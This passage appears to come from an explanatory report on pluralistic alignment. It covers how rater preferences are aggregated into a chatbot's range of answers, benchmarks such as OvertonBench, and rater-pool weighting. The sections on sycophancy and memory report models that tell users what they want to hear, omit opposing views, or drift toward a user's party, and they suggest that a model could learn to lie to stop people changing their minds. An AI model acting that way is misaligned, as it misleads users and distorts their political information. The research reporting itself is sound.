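| 50% | P and S |
| 30% | P, S and Q |

This kind of rule works well for the cycle of 35, 33 and 32 raters. P has 67 approvals, S has 68 and Q has 65, so a 50% threshold permits all three and nobody has to decide which is best.

However, the form that raters fill in affects the result. If the starting model offers two wordings of S, the 30 raters who like S best will give both their approvals to those wordings, and Q's support will drop from 40 to 10. A developer can avoid this by asking about each answer separately and letting raters accept as many as they like. But the result then depends on how demanding the raters are. If everyone accepts only their favourite, S gets 30 approvals and misses the 50% threshold, although nobody ranks it last.

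### Vetoes and equal approval

A threshold counts all raters together, so a 50% threshold permits P even though all 40 opponents reject it. To prevent this, a developer could give each group a veto over any answer that most of its members reject. In the main example, P's supporters veto Q, the opponents veto P, and only S remains. In the cycle, each of the three camps vetoes a different answer and none remain, so the developer needs a fallback, such as declining to answer. Vetoes also give a tiny group as much power as a large one, as does the rule that protects the worst-off group.

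Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a rule he calls maximum equal approval. As many people as possible on each side of a debate should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should say so. The developer measures this by surveying people on each side. Respondents can approve of an answer without liking it or agreeing with it. A supporter of the policy may find S dull and still think it presents the case for the policy fairly. Stray compares the rule to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

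Suppose the developer tests three versions of S on the 60 supporters and 40 opponents of the policy. The table gives the percentage who call each version fair.

| Version of S | Supporters | Opponents | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 90 | 50 | 74 |
| Version 2 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Version 3 | 90 | 72 | 83 |

Version 1 has more support overall than Version 2, but half of the opponents think Version 1 treats them unfairly, so Version 2 ranks higher under Stray's rule. The rule is ambiguous about Version 3. Its definition requires equal percentages, which Version 3 does not have. But Stray also tells developers to choose the answer with the highest approval that all sides can reach at once, and Version 3 reaches at least 72% on both sides. The second reading seems better, because requiring exact equality would mean rejecting an answer that both sides consider fairer.

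Another possible aim is a chatbot that never changes anyone's political views. Stray cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with several chatbots made people of all political leanings slightly more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. A developer could remove that effect in training by penalising any change in how people intend to vote. But this would penalise good arguments along with manipulation, and the model might learn to hide information or lie to stop people changing their minds.

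Equal approval still depends on who counts as a side. If people who deny that the climate is warming count as a side, an answer about climate change must satisfy as many of them as of everyone else. Stray presents the rule as a default for cases where nobody has "more specific knowledge" of what a good answer would be.

### Three ways to use a range

Once a developer has a permitted range, the model still has to do something with it. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish three kinds of pluralistic model:

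- An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
- A steerable pluralistic model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a culture or a school of philosophy.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

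If the range contains P, S and Q, an Overton pluralistic model would present all three positions to every user. A steerable model would give P to a user who asked for the case for the policy. A distributionally pluralistic model would give answers in the same 60–30–10 mix as picking a rater at random.

Training can move a model towards one kind of pluralism, in which each answer covers several views, and away from another, in which answers vary from one conversation to the next. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared versions of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, with and without the training that turns a language model into an assistant. They collected five answers to each of 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed topics. Most answers from the version without this training took one side. The assistant version usually presented both sides, and its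 five answers to a question were much more alike.

### Who decides what is reasonable

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Because an answer needs to meet only one of these two quite different standards, the definition can include both an unpopular scientific hypothesis with suggestive evidence and a misconception that many people share. Developers may add their own restrictions, for example for safety.

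To apply the definition, Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers, and polling people on which groups of answers are reasonable. A group would need a minimum level of support to be accepted, which amounts to an approval threshold. Experts could judge instead, but it would be hard to have them judge enough questions. A badly drawn range can produce false balance, where a weak position appears to have the same standing as a strong one. A model could reduce this risk by stating how much support or evidence each position has, though Sorensen and colleagues noted that models in 2024 struggled to do so.

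The range also depends on whose judgments the developer collects. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work available by October 2026 and found 29 studies that specified both a pluralistic aim and the people whose views defined success. Only four of these studied Overton pluralism, and all four treated a single population as a whole. None compared several countries or subgroups to see whether a model covers the range of views within each.

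Because a reply can also include views that hardly anyone holds, coverage needs a second measure alongside it, here called validity.

coverage = permitted answers that the reply includes ÷ all permitted answers

validity = permitted answers that the reply includes ÷ all answers that the reply includes

With a 50% threshold, the permitted range is P and S. A reply that presents P, S and Q has coverage of 1 but validity of 2/3. A reply that presents P alone has validity of 1 but coverage of 1/2. Lowering the threshold to 30% adds Q to the range, so the reply with all three scores 1 on both measures. People who accuse a chatbot of false balance and people who accuse it of leaving views out may therefore be applying different thresholds to the same reply.

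### Measuring coverage with OvertonBench

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured coverage by asking people whether a model's answer represented them. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, of which 15 concern politics and 45 concern values and everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Each participant received three questions and did three things for each:

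1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They rated answers from eight models on how well each represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They voted on at least ten other participants' statements, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.

An algorithm adapted from Pol.is, an online tool for public consultation, then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint. The political questions averaged 9.6 groups and the others 7.1. The groups seem to reflect real differences, since participants agreed with 85% of the statements they judged from their own group and 49% of those from other groups.

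An answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it give the answer an average rating of at least 4. A model's score is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over the questions. Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1, with DeepSeek V3 highest. Counting a viewpoint as covered when any of the eight models covers it gives a score of only 0.69. Seven of the eight models covered none of the six viewpoints on gun control.

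A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, which raises the average to 0.48. A hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.52, and DeepSeek V3 was the only real model to score higher.

The low unweighted scores partly reflect how the benchmark counts viewpoints. Only about 60 people judged each question, so some viewpoint groups are tiny. On gay conversion therapy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.15 because it covered only two of 13 viewpoints, although those two groups contained 82% of the participants. The published figures imply that each of the other 11 viewpoints belonged to one person. The benchmark does not assess whether a viewpoint is reasonable, so one person's unusual combination of votes counts as much as a position that half the participants hold.

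The cut-off makes the test stricter too. Poole-Dayan and colleagues define a viewpoint as covered if a majority of its holders feel represented, but they measure this with the average rating. If seven of ten people give an answer a 4 and three give it a 2, most of them feel well represented, but the average is 3.4, which is below the cut-off, so the viewpoint counts as missing.

Rankings also depend on the topic. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage on the political questions and the second lowest on the rest. DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the rest. A single overall score is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles contested politics.

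### An AI judge in place of participants

Repeating the survey for every new model would be slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether an AI judge could predict people's ratings. For each participant, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written statement and the ratings of seven answers, and had it predict the rating of the eighth. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 for using the average of the participant's other seven ratings.

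They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the resulting model scores and the human ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But each test replaced only one model's human ratings with predicted ones and kept the human ratings for the other seven, which makes agreement much easier. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores alone gives a correlation of about 0.26 with the human ranking, mainly because the judge ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and people ranked it seventh. Without Claude, the correlation is about 0.68.

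The test also covered only the 15 political questions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used the judge to score three models released in 2025. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19. The judge overrated Claude by 0.10, so small differences between such scores mean little.

A coverage score, whether from people or from a judge, also doesn't show which views are missing, so two models that both score 0.4 could omit entirely different positions. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) makes this criticism of existing measures and proposes tracking which themes become more or less prominent in models' answers. OvertonBench also does not penalize false claims or positions that nobody holds, as long as participants still feel represented.

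### Coverage and perceived slant

People can feel that an answer includes their view and still think it favours the other side. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) studied perceived slant by having people compare pairs of model answers to 30 political questions and judge whether the answers favoured Democrats or Republicans. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used 15 of the same questions, so they could compare the two measures for seven models.

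All seven models had slant scores on the Democratic side, and the more slanted ones tended to have higher coverage (a correlation of −0.41, where negative slant scores favour Democrats). The model with the highest coverage, o4-mini, was the second most slanted in the earlier study. One possible explanation is that a bland, centrist answer looks neutral because it leaves out most positions, while an answer with many arguments gives readers more to object to.

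Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off, though. If the two measures were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still appear more than a third of the time. The comparison is better evidence that neutrality and coverage are different. Stray's rule combines parts of both, since it is based on whether people feel represented, as OvertonBench is, and also requires the two sides to feel equally represented.

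### Training a model to cover more views

Developers can also reward coverage directly. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train a model to list several perspectives on a situation and then summarise them. Each situation comes with a set of reference perspectives, and a smaller model matches these to the ones in the reply. The reward is

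reward = a · coverage + b · uniqueness + a small bonus for correct format

Coverage is the share of reference perspectives that the reply matches. Each perspective in the reply can match only one reference, so a vague sentence cannot count several times. Uniqueness is the number of distinct perspectives in the reply divided by the total number. Fu and colleagues set a to five times b.

Without the uniqueness term, replies kept growing during training because the model gained extra matches by padding them. Giving the term too much weight reduced coverage.

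On the researchers' own test set, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, improved from 27 to 47 out of 100 on an automatic measure of how well replies matched the reference perspectives. The much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39 when told to cover many perspectives. On the OvertonBench questions, where an AI judge estimated the coverage, Qwen3-8B improved less, from 0.34 to 0.43, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.44.

An AI model generated most of the reference perspectives, and people then reviewed them. A model trained this way therefore learns to cover another model's predictions of what people think. The reward also has no term for validity, so an invented perspective that resembles none of the others is not penalized and may raise the uniqueness score.

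### Choosing a short list of statements

If a question has nine viewpoints, a reply that covers them all may be too long to read. The developer could keep only the statements that the most raters approve, but a majority can then fill the whole list. For example, if 60 raters approve all five statements in favour of a policy and 40 others approve all five statements against it, the five most approved statements are all in favour.

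Social choice theorists have developed committee-election rules that prevent this. If a list has five places and there are 100 raters, each place should represent 20 of them, so the 60 supporters get three statements and the 40 opponents get two. Such rules normally need a fixed list of candidates, which free-form opinions do not provide. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues therefore had a language model write the candidate statements.

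Their procedure produces a list of five statements roughly as follows. Participants first describe their opinions in their own words. The language model then writes the statement that some fifth of the participants would all agree with most strongly. The procedure assigns those people to the statement, sets them aside, and repeats the step with the remaining people until the list is full.

If the model predicts agreement accurately, the list is guaranteed not to omit any statement that a fifth of the participants would all rate at, say, 4 out of 5 or higher while all rating their assigned statements below 4. This protects people who share a view without anyone having to define groups in advance, but only if enough people share it. In the main example, the ten raters who put Q first would be guaranteed a statement of their own only if the list had at least ten statements. The language model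 also has a great deal of influence, because a view that it cannot express well will look less popular than it is.

### When the chatbot knows who is asking

Researchers usually measure coverage as if the user had asked a neutral question. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, tested what happens when users reveal what they believe. They took about 1,200 discussions from Reddit forums on politics, economics and personal conflicts, split the comments into single claims, and grouped the claims into viewpoints. They checked how many of these viewpoints appeared in a model's answer. When the user had stated a belief, the answers covered fewer viewpoints and tended to leave out opposing ones.

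A stated belief also affected models' judgments of public opinion. GPT-4.1 was shown two views from the forum on personal conflicts and identified the more popular one 77.4% of the time when the user stated no belief, but 71.2% of the time when the user stated one. Reddit users are not typical of the public, and a peer reviewer pointed out that Mundada and colleagues had not shown that people perceive higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic. Still, this kind of failure would undermine any range of acceptable answers set with neutral prompts, because the users who most need to see another view may be the least likely to get it.

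Training on several people's perspectives may reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tests a method of this kind on personal conflicts described from both sides. Of the methods compared, that method was the least likely to tell both parties they were in the right.

Steerable models are designed to adapt to the user, which may have side effects. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) aligned four small open models to each of 13 US groups, defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. One method named the group in the prompt, and two others trained the model on the answers that group members most often gave in Pew surveys.

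Direct preference optimisation worked best. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, it raised how often a model chose its own group's answer from 29% to 41%. Naming the group in the prompt raised it to only 30%. Every group gained from the training, but the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups widened on all five characteristics, clearly so for party, gender and marital status.

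Zhao and colleagues then measured sycophancy in seven ways, using test questions that did not reveal who was asking. Models aligned to Democrats generally became more affirming towards people who described a conflict in which they were at fault, while models aligned to Republicans became less so. The models aligned to Democrats were also less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user challenged it. Changes like these go in opposite directions, so they can cancel out in an average over the seven measures. Nine of the 52 models trained with direct preference optimisation barely changed on average but shifted by more than a standard deviation on at least one measure.

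Some of these shifts may not be sycophancy. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, a model that has learned a group's views about family duty will judge a family quarrel differently, no matter who asks. Their training data also kept only each group's most common answer, so a model trained to represent Republicans doesn't reflect the views of Republicans who disagree with that answer.

Chatbots can also adapt without being asked. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) studied 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the US midterm elections of November 2026 (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). Participants asked ChatGPT the same political questions from their own accounts, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer's slant from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican) without being told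 the memory setting.

With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the scale. Only two of 576 answers to questions about how to vote contained an outright recommendation. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, not from their sources or tone. These results are preliminary and the effect is small, but it means that two users with different politics can get slightly different ranges of argument from the same model without choosing to.

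### Should preferences set the range at all?

Thresholds, vetoes and coverage scores all start from what people accept or believe. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong foundation. A choice between two answers does not reveal the reasons behind it, and people's values may not reduce to a single scale. They propose that an AI system should follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. A good reference librarian, for instance, follows professional standards of accuracy and fairness when recommending books about a disputed policy, rather than polling visitors.

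People disagree about norms too. The 32 raters in the cycle who find S evasive would probably reject a norm that required a survey of both sides. If the developer asks the public which norms to adopt, it again needs a rule for combining the answers. But people who will never agree about the policy might still agree that a chatbot should state the best argument on each side. On this view, people's preferences help decide how the chatbot should treat a dispute, not which position it should take.

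A second objection is that raters can be wrong about facts. If 60% of raters believed that the Berlin Wall fell in 1991, a 50% threshold would permit that answer. A developer could prevent this by checking answers for accuracy first and asking raters about only those that pass. This works for the Berlin Wall, but some factual questions have more than one defensible answer, such as when Malaysia became independent. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* tests four models on 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a public database, and finds that none reliably acknowledges the dispute. A developer who used such models to check facts could exclude legitimate answers. Opponents on a disputed policy often disagree about the facts too, so they would also contest the accuracy check.

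Approval also cannot justify violating someone's rights. Ninety of a hundred raters might accept an answer that demeans the other ten, and it would pass even a 90% threshold. A group veto would stop it only if the ten belonged to a recognised group, whereas a right should protect even a single person. Developers can rule out certain answers before anyone votes, as Sorensen and colleagues allow. They then have to decide which rights count and what to do when rights conflict with each other or, as in Sen's theorem, with a unanimous preference. Some limits, such as not revealing a private person's medical history, would cause little argument, but others, such as where criticism of a religion becomes an attack on its followers, are among the questions raters disagree about most.

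## What changes when the rater pool changes

Suppose the hundred raters in the main example are not typical of the people who will use the chatbot. The raters split 60–30–10 between the rankings P, S, Q; S, Q, P; and Q, S, P, but the users split 45–35–20. The table applies the same rules to both groups and assumes that everyone accepts their top two answers.

| Rule | Pool (60–30–10) | Population (45–35–20) |
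|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majorities | P | S |
| Borda rule | S | S |
| 50% approval threshold | P and S | S and Q |
| A random person's favourite | 60% P, 30% S, 10% Q | 45% P, 35% S, 20% Q |

P loses its majorities because 55% of the population prefer both S and Q to it. For the same reason, approval of P falls to 45% and approval of Q rises to 55%, so the two answers swap places in the permitted range. S wins under the Borda rule either way, but only because it was already ahead. A skewed pool does the most damage when opinion is close to a point where the rule's result changes, as it often is on contested questions.

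### Quotas and weights

A developer can correct a skewed rater pool while recruiting or afterwards. With quota sampling, the developer decides in advance how many raters to take from each category, such as an age group or region, and stops recruiting from a category once it is full. Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to running a survey. They recommend defining the target population first, setting quotas, and recruiting through several channels to reach people a single channel would miss.

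Reweighting leaves the pool as it is but counts some raters' judgments more than others'. Barratt, Angeris and Boyd (2020), in *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting*, give the example of a dataset that is 70% female, used to draw conclusions about a population that is 50% female. The simplest correction, called post-stratification, gives each person in a group the weight

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the pool

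Each woman's answers then count 0.71 times (50/70) and each man's 1.67 times (50/30).

In the main example, suppose 80 of the raters are younger and 20 are older, while the population is half and half. If 70% of younger people and 20% of older people put P first, the pool contains 56 + 4 = 60 supporters of P. The weights are 0.625 for younger raters and 2.5 for older ones, so P's weighted support is 35 + 10 = 45, matching the 45% support in the population. To use the weights in training, the developer multiplies each comparison's term in the reward model's loss by the weight of the rater who made it.

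Weighting by age works here because age accounts for the whole difference between the pool and the population. Suppose instead that P's supporters were more likely to sign up whatever their age, so that 60% of raters in each age group put P first. Weighting by age would then leave P's support at 60%. Quotas have the same weakness, because they control how many people come from each category but not which people in that category volunteer.

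Weighting also makes the result less precise. Because 20 of the hundred raters carry half the total weight, the pool gives about as much information as 64 unweighted raters, by the usual approximation in survey statistics. Finer categories reduce precision further, and no weight can represent a group that is missing from the pool.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested reweighting in a simulation. They started from real judgments of 3,000 tweets and created two equally common types of rater. Strict raters were more likely than average to call a tweet offensive and lenient raters were less likely, by 5 to 30 percentage points. A representative pool had six raters of each type for every tweet, while a skewed pool had six lenient raters and three strict ones. To correct the skew, they duplicated the strict raters' judgments.

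Classifiers trained on the skewed pool were worse at predicting what share of people would find a tweet offensive, and with the correction they did as well as classifiers trained on the representative pool. But accuracy on the yes-or-no label hardly differed between pools. If a skewed pool changes a 90% share to 75%, the majority label stays the same. A developer who checks only accuracy against majority labels could therefore miss a badly skewed pool.

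The correction helped with hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, only on the tweets that divided raters most evenly. The simulation was also favourable to reweighting, because the two types explained all the systematic differences between raters and the researchers knew everyone's type. Eckman and colleagues point out that real weights reduce bias only if they are based on characteristics related to the judgments, and that some raters misreport their characteristics.

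### Who the raters have been

The best-known rater pool is still InstructGPT's 40 contractors. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI selected raters who often agreed with each other, and Anthropic's raters were mostly white crowd workers.

Selecting raters who agree with the others makes sense when disagreement comes from carelessness, but on a contested question it can remove everyone who holds a particular view. In the main example, a supporter of P agrees with a randomly chosen rater on 70% of comparisons. The figure is 57% for a rater who ranks the answers S, Q, P and 30% for one who ranks them Q, S, P. A developer who required at least 60% agreement would keep only P's supporters.

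Much less is public about current pools. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis that found developers of major models virtually stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds after 2022. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the questions also changed. One question covers the pay, location and labour protections of the people who produce training data, but none covers their age, religion or politics. A company could therefore get a perfect score without revealing whose opinions shaped its model.

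For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used an AI model to extract information about 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers usually described how researchers recruited raters and how much material the raters judged, but often omitted the raters' social backgrounds, language skills and pay. These omissions were especially common when people were evaluating a model's output.

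PRISM, a public dataset released in 2024, records people's ratings of their own conversations with chatbots, along with their age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and marital status. Its raters come from more than ten countries. DICES, a public dataset released in 2023, contains many people's ratings of the same conversations. In its larger part, 119 raters from the United States and India judged the safety of 990 chatbot conversations, with an average of 52 raters for each.

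PRISM can show what people in different places choose to talk about and how they react, but because only one person rates each conversation, a difference in ratings may come from the conversation instead of the person. DICES measures how raters disagree about the same conversation, but its rater pool is much smaller and covers only two countries.

### When region and demography predict judgments

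In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for safety datasets that recorded both where raters came from and their demographics. They found 1,062 candidate records, but only eight datasets qualified, including PRISM and DICES. They then tested whether demographics and region helped predict a rater's judgments, after accounting for how bad each item was and how strict each rater was.

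Demography here means age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. Region means the cultural zone of the rater's country on Inglehart and Welzel's map, which is based on the World Values Survey. The table gives the percentage of the variance between raters that each factor explains. Brackets mark results that were not statistically significant.

| Dataset | What people rated | Demography | Region | Region, after allowing for demography |
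|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 8.9 | 2.6 | (none) |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | (4.4) | 18.4 | 18.5 |
| PRISM | Chatbot conversations | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| DICES | Chatbot conversations | 7.4 | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | (10.5) | (1.7) | (2.1) |
| D3 | Offensive text | 0.8 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| CREHate | Toxic text | 5.6 | (0.4) | 1.1 |
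| Severity | Harmful topics | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Region improved predictions beyond demography in six of the eight datasets. The two exceptions had little regional variety. In NLPositionality, 97% of the raters belonged to one cultural zone, and DIVE recruited people who lived in the United Kingdom or the United States. Region explained much more than demography in D3, which had over 4,000 raters from many countries, but D3 did not record ethnicity. The highest figure, for CulturalFrames, is hard to interpret because raters from each culture judged a different set of images.

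Region therefore seems to matter when a pool spans several regions, and demography still matters within a single region. But each explained only about 5% of the variance between raters on average, so neither predicts an individual's ratings well, and people who share an age group, gender and region still differ widely.

Small average effects can still change the verdict on particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups by whether their values lean traditional or secular, and towards survival or self-expression. They called an item culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one group would probably consider it unsafe. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items met this definition. In DICES, 107 of the 990 conversations were probably unsafe only to the group with the Indian raters, and 23 only to the group with the American raters.

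The 10% figure is a rough estimate. A group needed only three raters on an item to count, so two people out of three could cause the item to be classified as culturally sensitive if the other groups clearly considered it safe. With a stricter standard of proof, the rate fell to about 3%. The 10% figure could also be too low, because most of the datasets had very few or no raters from at least one of the four groups.

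An AI model that could predict each group's judgments would make a diverse pool much cheaper, so Saakyan and colleagues tested four models on this task. On D3, which covers all four groups, none consistently did better than labelling everything unsafe. Models trained to spot the culturally sensitive items were somewhat more successful. A developer could use them to decide which items to show to a wider range of people, but would still need those people's ratings.

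### Training models on different groups' ratings

The datasets show that groups judge answers differently, but not whether models trained on those judgments also differ. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and trained models on them. Each person rated five chatbot replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and the replies came from a model without safety training, sometimes instructed to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

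Raters disagreed on 85% of the items. Any difference on a five-point scale counted as disagreement, even one between "disagree" and "strongly disagree". Three raters who were each equally likely to choose either of those two options would differ 75% of the time, so the 85% figure is weak evidence of conflicting values.

The differences between groups are more informative. Ali and colleagues report them as percentages, such as men rating replies "18% less toxic" than women, but these percentages are differences in odds. The last column of the table converts them into a form that is easier to picture.

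| Comparison | Rating | Difference in odds | If 50% of the second group agreed, how many in the first would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxic | −18% | 45% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotionally aware | +27% | 56% |
| Black and White raters | Emotionally aware | +44% | 59% |
| People aged 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpful | −41% | 37% |

Raters' politics and ethnicity made no significant difference to toxicity ratings, and Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five scales. A rater quota may therefore matter for some judgments but not others.

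Ali and colleagues then trained seven small open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. On scales from 0 to 1, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White raters' feedback scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters' feedback. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. These gaps are modest, but they show that the choice of raters can measurably change a model's behaviour.

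These scores do not show that one group's model is better. They came from an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with two human experts about 85% of the time on a sample of 50 replies. Nobody asked conservatives or Black users to judge the models trained on their own groups' feedback, and they might have found those models more emotionally aware than the AI judge did.

How the researchers combined the ratings had larger effects. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models. The label counts follow from the descriptions of the methods.

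| Method | Labels for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each reply | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| Take one rater at random | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous replies | about 260 | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information about safety, because keeping it worked 53% better than majority voting. But the method that keeps every rating also uses three times as many labels, and the consensus method discards about 85% of the replies. The difference in the amount of data could explain much of the difference in results.

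Averaging and majority voting are easier to compare because both reduce each reply to one label, although the number of usable pairs may still differ. Averaging did much better than majority voting and almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it also removes disagreement from the training data. Majority voting may have done little better than picking one rater because, with about three raters and five options, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. The most likely lesson is that developers should keep information about how strongly people rated a reply. The results don't show that developers must also preserve conflicting views.

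A comparison of rating scales fits this explanation. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with the three-point scale and 0.198 with the two-point scale, though the two-point scale also excluded all neutral ratings.

We also can't learn much from the experiment about questions such as the disputed policy. Nearly everyone wants a chatbot to be less toxic, even if they draw the line in different places, so a model can improve by most people's standards at once. But we can't use toxicity scores to decide which side should prevail on the policy.

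### Why a demographic quota does not represent an opinion

Ali and colleagues measured how well people within each group agreed about toxicity, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The values were 0.33 for conservatives, 0.39 for liberals, 0.35 for White raters, 0.44 for Black raters, and 0.38 for both women and men. Even Black raters, who agreed with each other most, disagreed 56% as much as they would have by chance.

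Some of that disagreement is carelessness, but conservatives still differ enough that it is hard to speak of "the conservative view" of a reply. If a developer reserves a place for a conservative, the opinion it gets depends heavily on which conservative is chosen. In the main example, age strongly predicts whether someone puts P first (70% of younger people do, but only 20% of older people). Even so, a panel with three older people would include no older supporter of P about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

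Larger numbers solve this problem for a population as a whole because individual differences average out. But members of a group can still disagree, and the finished model can still treat particular groups incorrectly. Wu and Bodhwani describe two equally large groups, where 80% of the first and 20% of the second choose option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second matches the overall figure of 50% but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

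Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes the composition of the panel an explicit choice. The developer trains a model to predict how each rater would judge a new item, and the user then specifies the jury's makeup, for example six women and six men. The system draws raters who fit the description, predicts their judgments, and combines these into a verdict. It repeats the draw so that the result does not depend on one jury. Ali and colleagues note that modelling raters individually can recover minority views that a majority vote over the original data would lose.

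In the main example, a 12-person jury of ten younger people and two older ones would include 7.4 supporters of P on average, so P would beat S more often than not. A jury with six of each would include 5.4 supporters of P on average, and S would win more often than P. The raters and the predictions are the same in both cases. The designer changed the outcome by naming a different jury, which at least lets others see the choice and object to it.

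The designer still has to decide which characteristics to specify, and a jury balanced by gender could be badly unbalanced by religion. The predictions are also least reliable for people who have rated few items. AI models had trouble with regional judgments on D3, which is a reason to check the predictions against real people.

### What the rule does with a better pool

Correcting the rater pool in the main example doubles the share of raters who put Q first, from 10% to 20%, but under standard training this changes almost nothing for those raters. The reward model scores S 0.63 higher than P and 0.84 higher than Q. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often and β, the strength of optimisation, is 10, the trained model gives S 99.8% of the time. With the skewed pool, it gave S 81% of the time and P 19%.

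The more representative pool produces the narrower model. The corrected pool has the right shares of opinion, but the Borda rule turns those shares into a wider lead for S, and strong optimisation then removes nearly everything else. With β at 1, the same pool produces 51% S, 27% P and 22% Q. Someone who wants the model's answers to reflect the population therefore has to change the training as well as the raters. Under pairwise majorities, the better pool does change the winner.

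Real judgments can disappear in the same way. One comment in D3 attacks the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries considered it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. Both groups were in the pool, yet a majority vote of these 13 raters would label the comment inoffensive by eight to five. Giving the groups equal weight would produce a tie. Saakyan and colleagues count the comment among the roughly 10% of items that a narrow pool would miss, but only because they treat one group's objection as enough, which in effect gives each group a veto.

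*Pluralis v0.1*, a set of safety tests for AI models that interpret images, combines local representation with majority voting. Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) worked with teams in six Asian countries to write its 6,448 prompts about local laws and customs. In one, the user shows a picture of a clock and asks whether to give it as a present. This is taboo in Chinese culture because the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral. Three raters who know the local culture judge each reply in a sample, and the majority's choice becomes the label.

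This prevents people in one country from outvoting those in another, but a majority within a country can still outvote a minority. The small panels also add noise. If 60% of a country's people consider a reply appropriate and 40% do not, at least two of three randomly chosen raters will hold the minority view 35% of the time. Parrish and colleagues keep the individual labels, so other researchers can measure how often the local raters disagreed.

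Xu and colleagues urge all developers of preference data to publish individual judgments. HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated answers, originally gave only the average of five people's scores, but a later release added the separate ratings. With separate ratings and some information about the raters, an outsider can reweight the pool or try another rule for combining the scores, which the averages alone do not allow.

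## Public input into written rules for models

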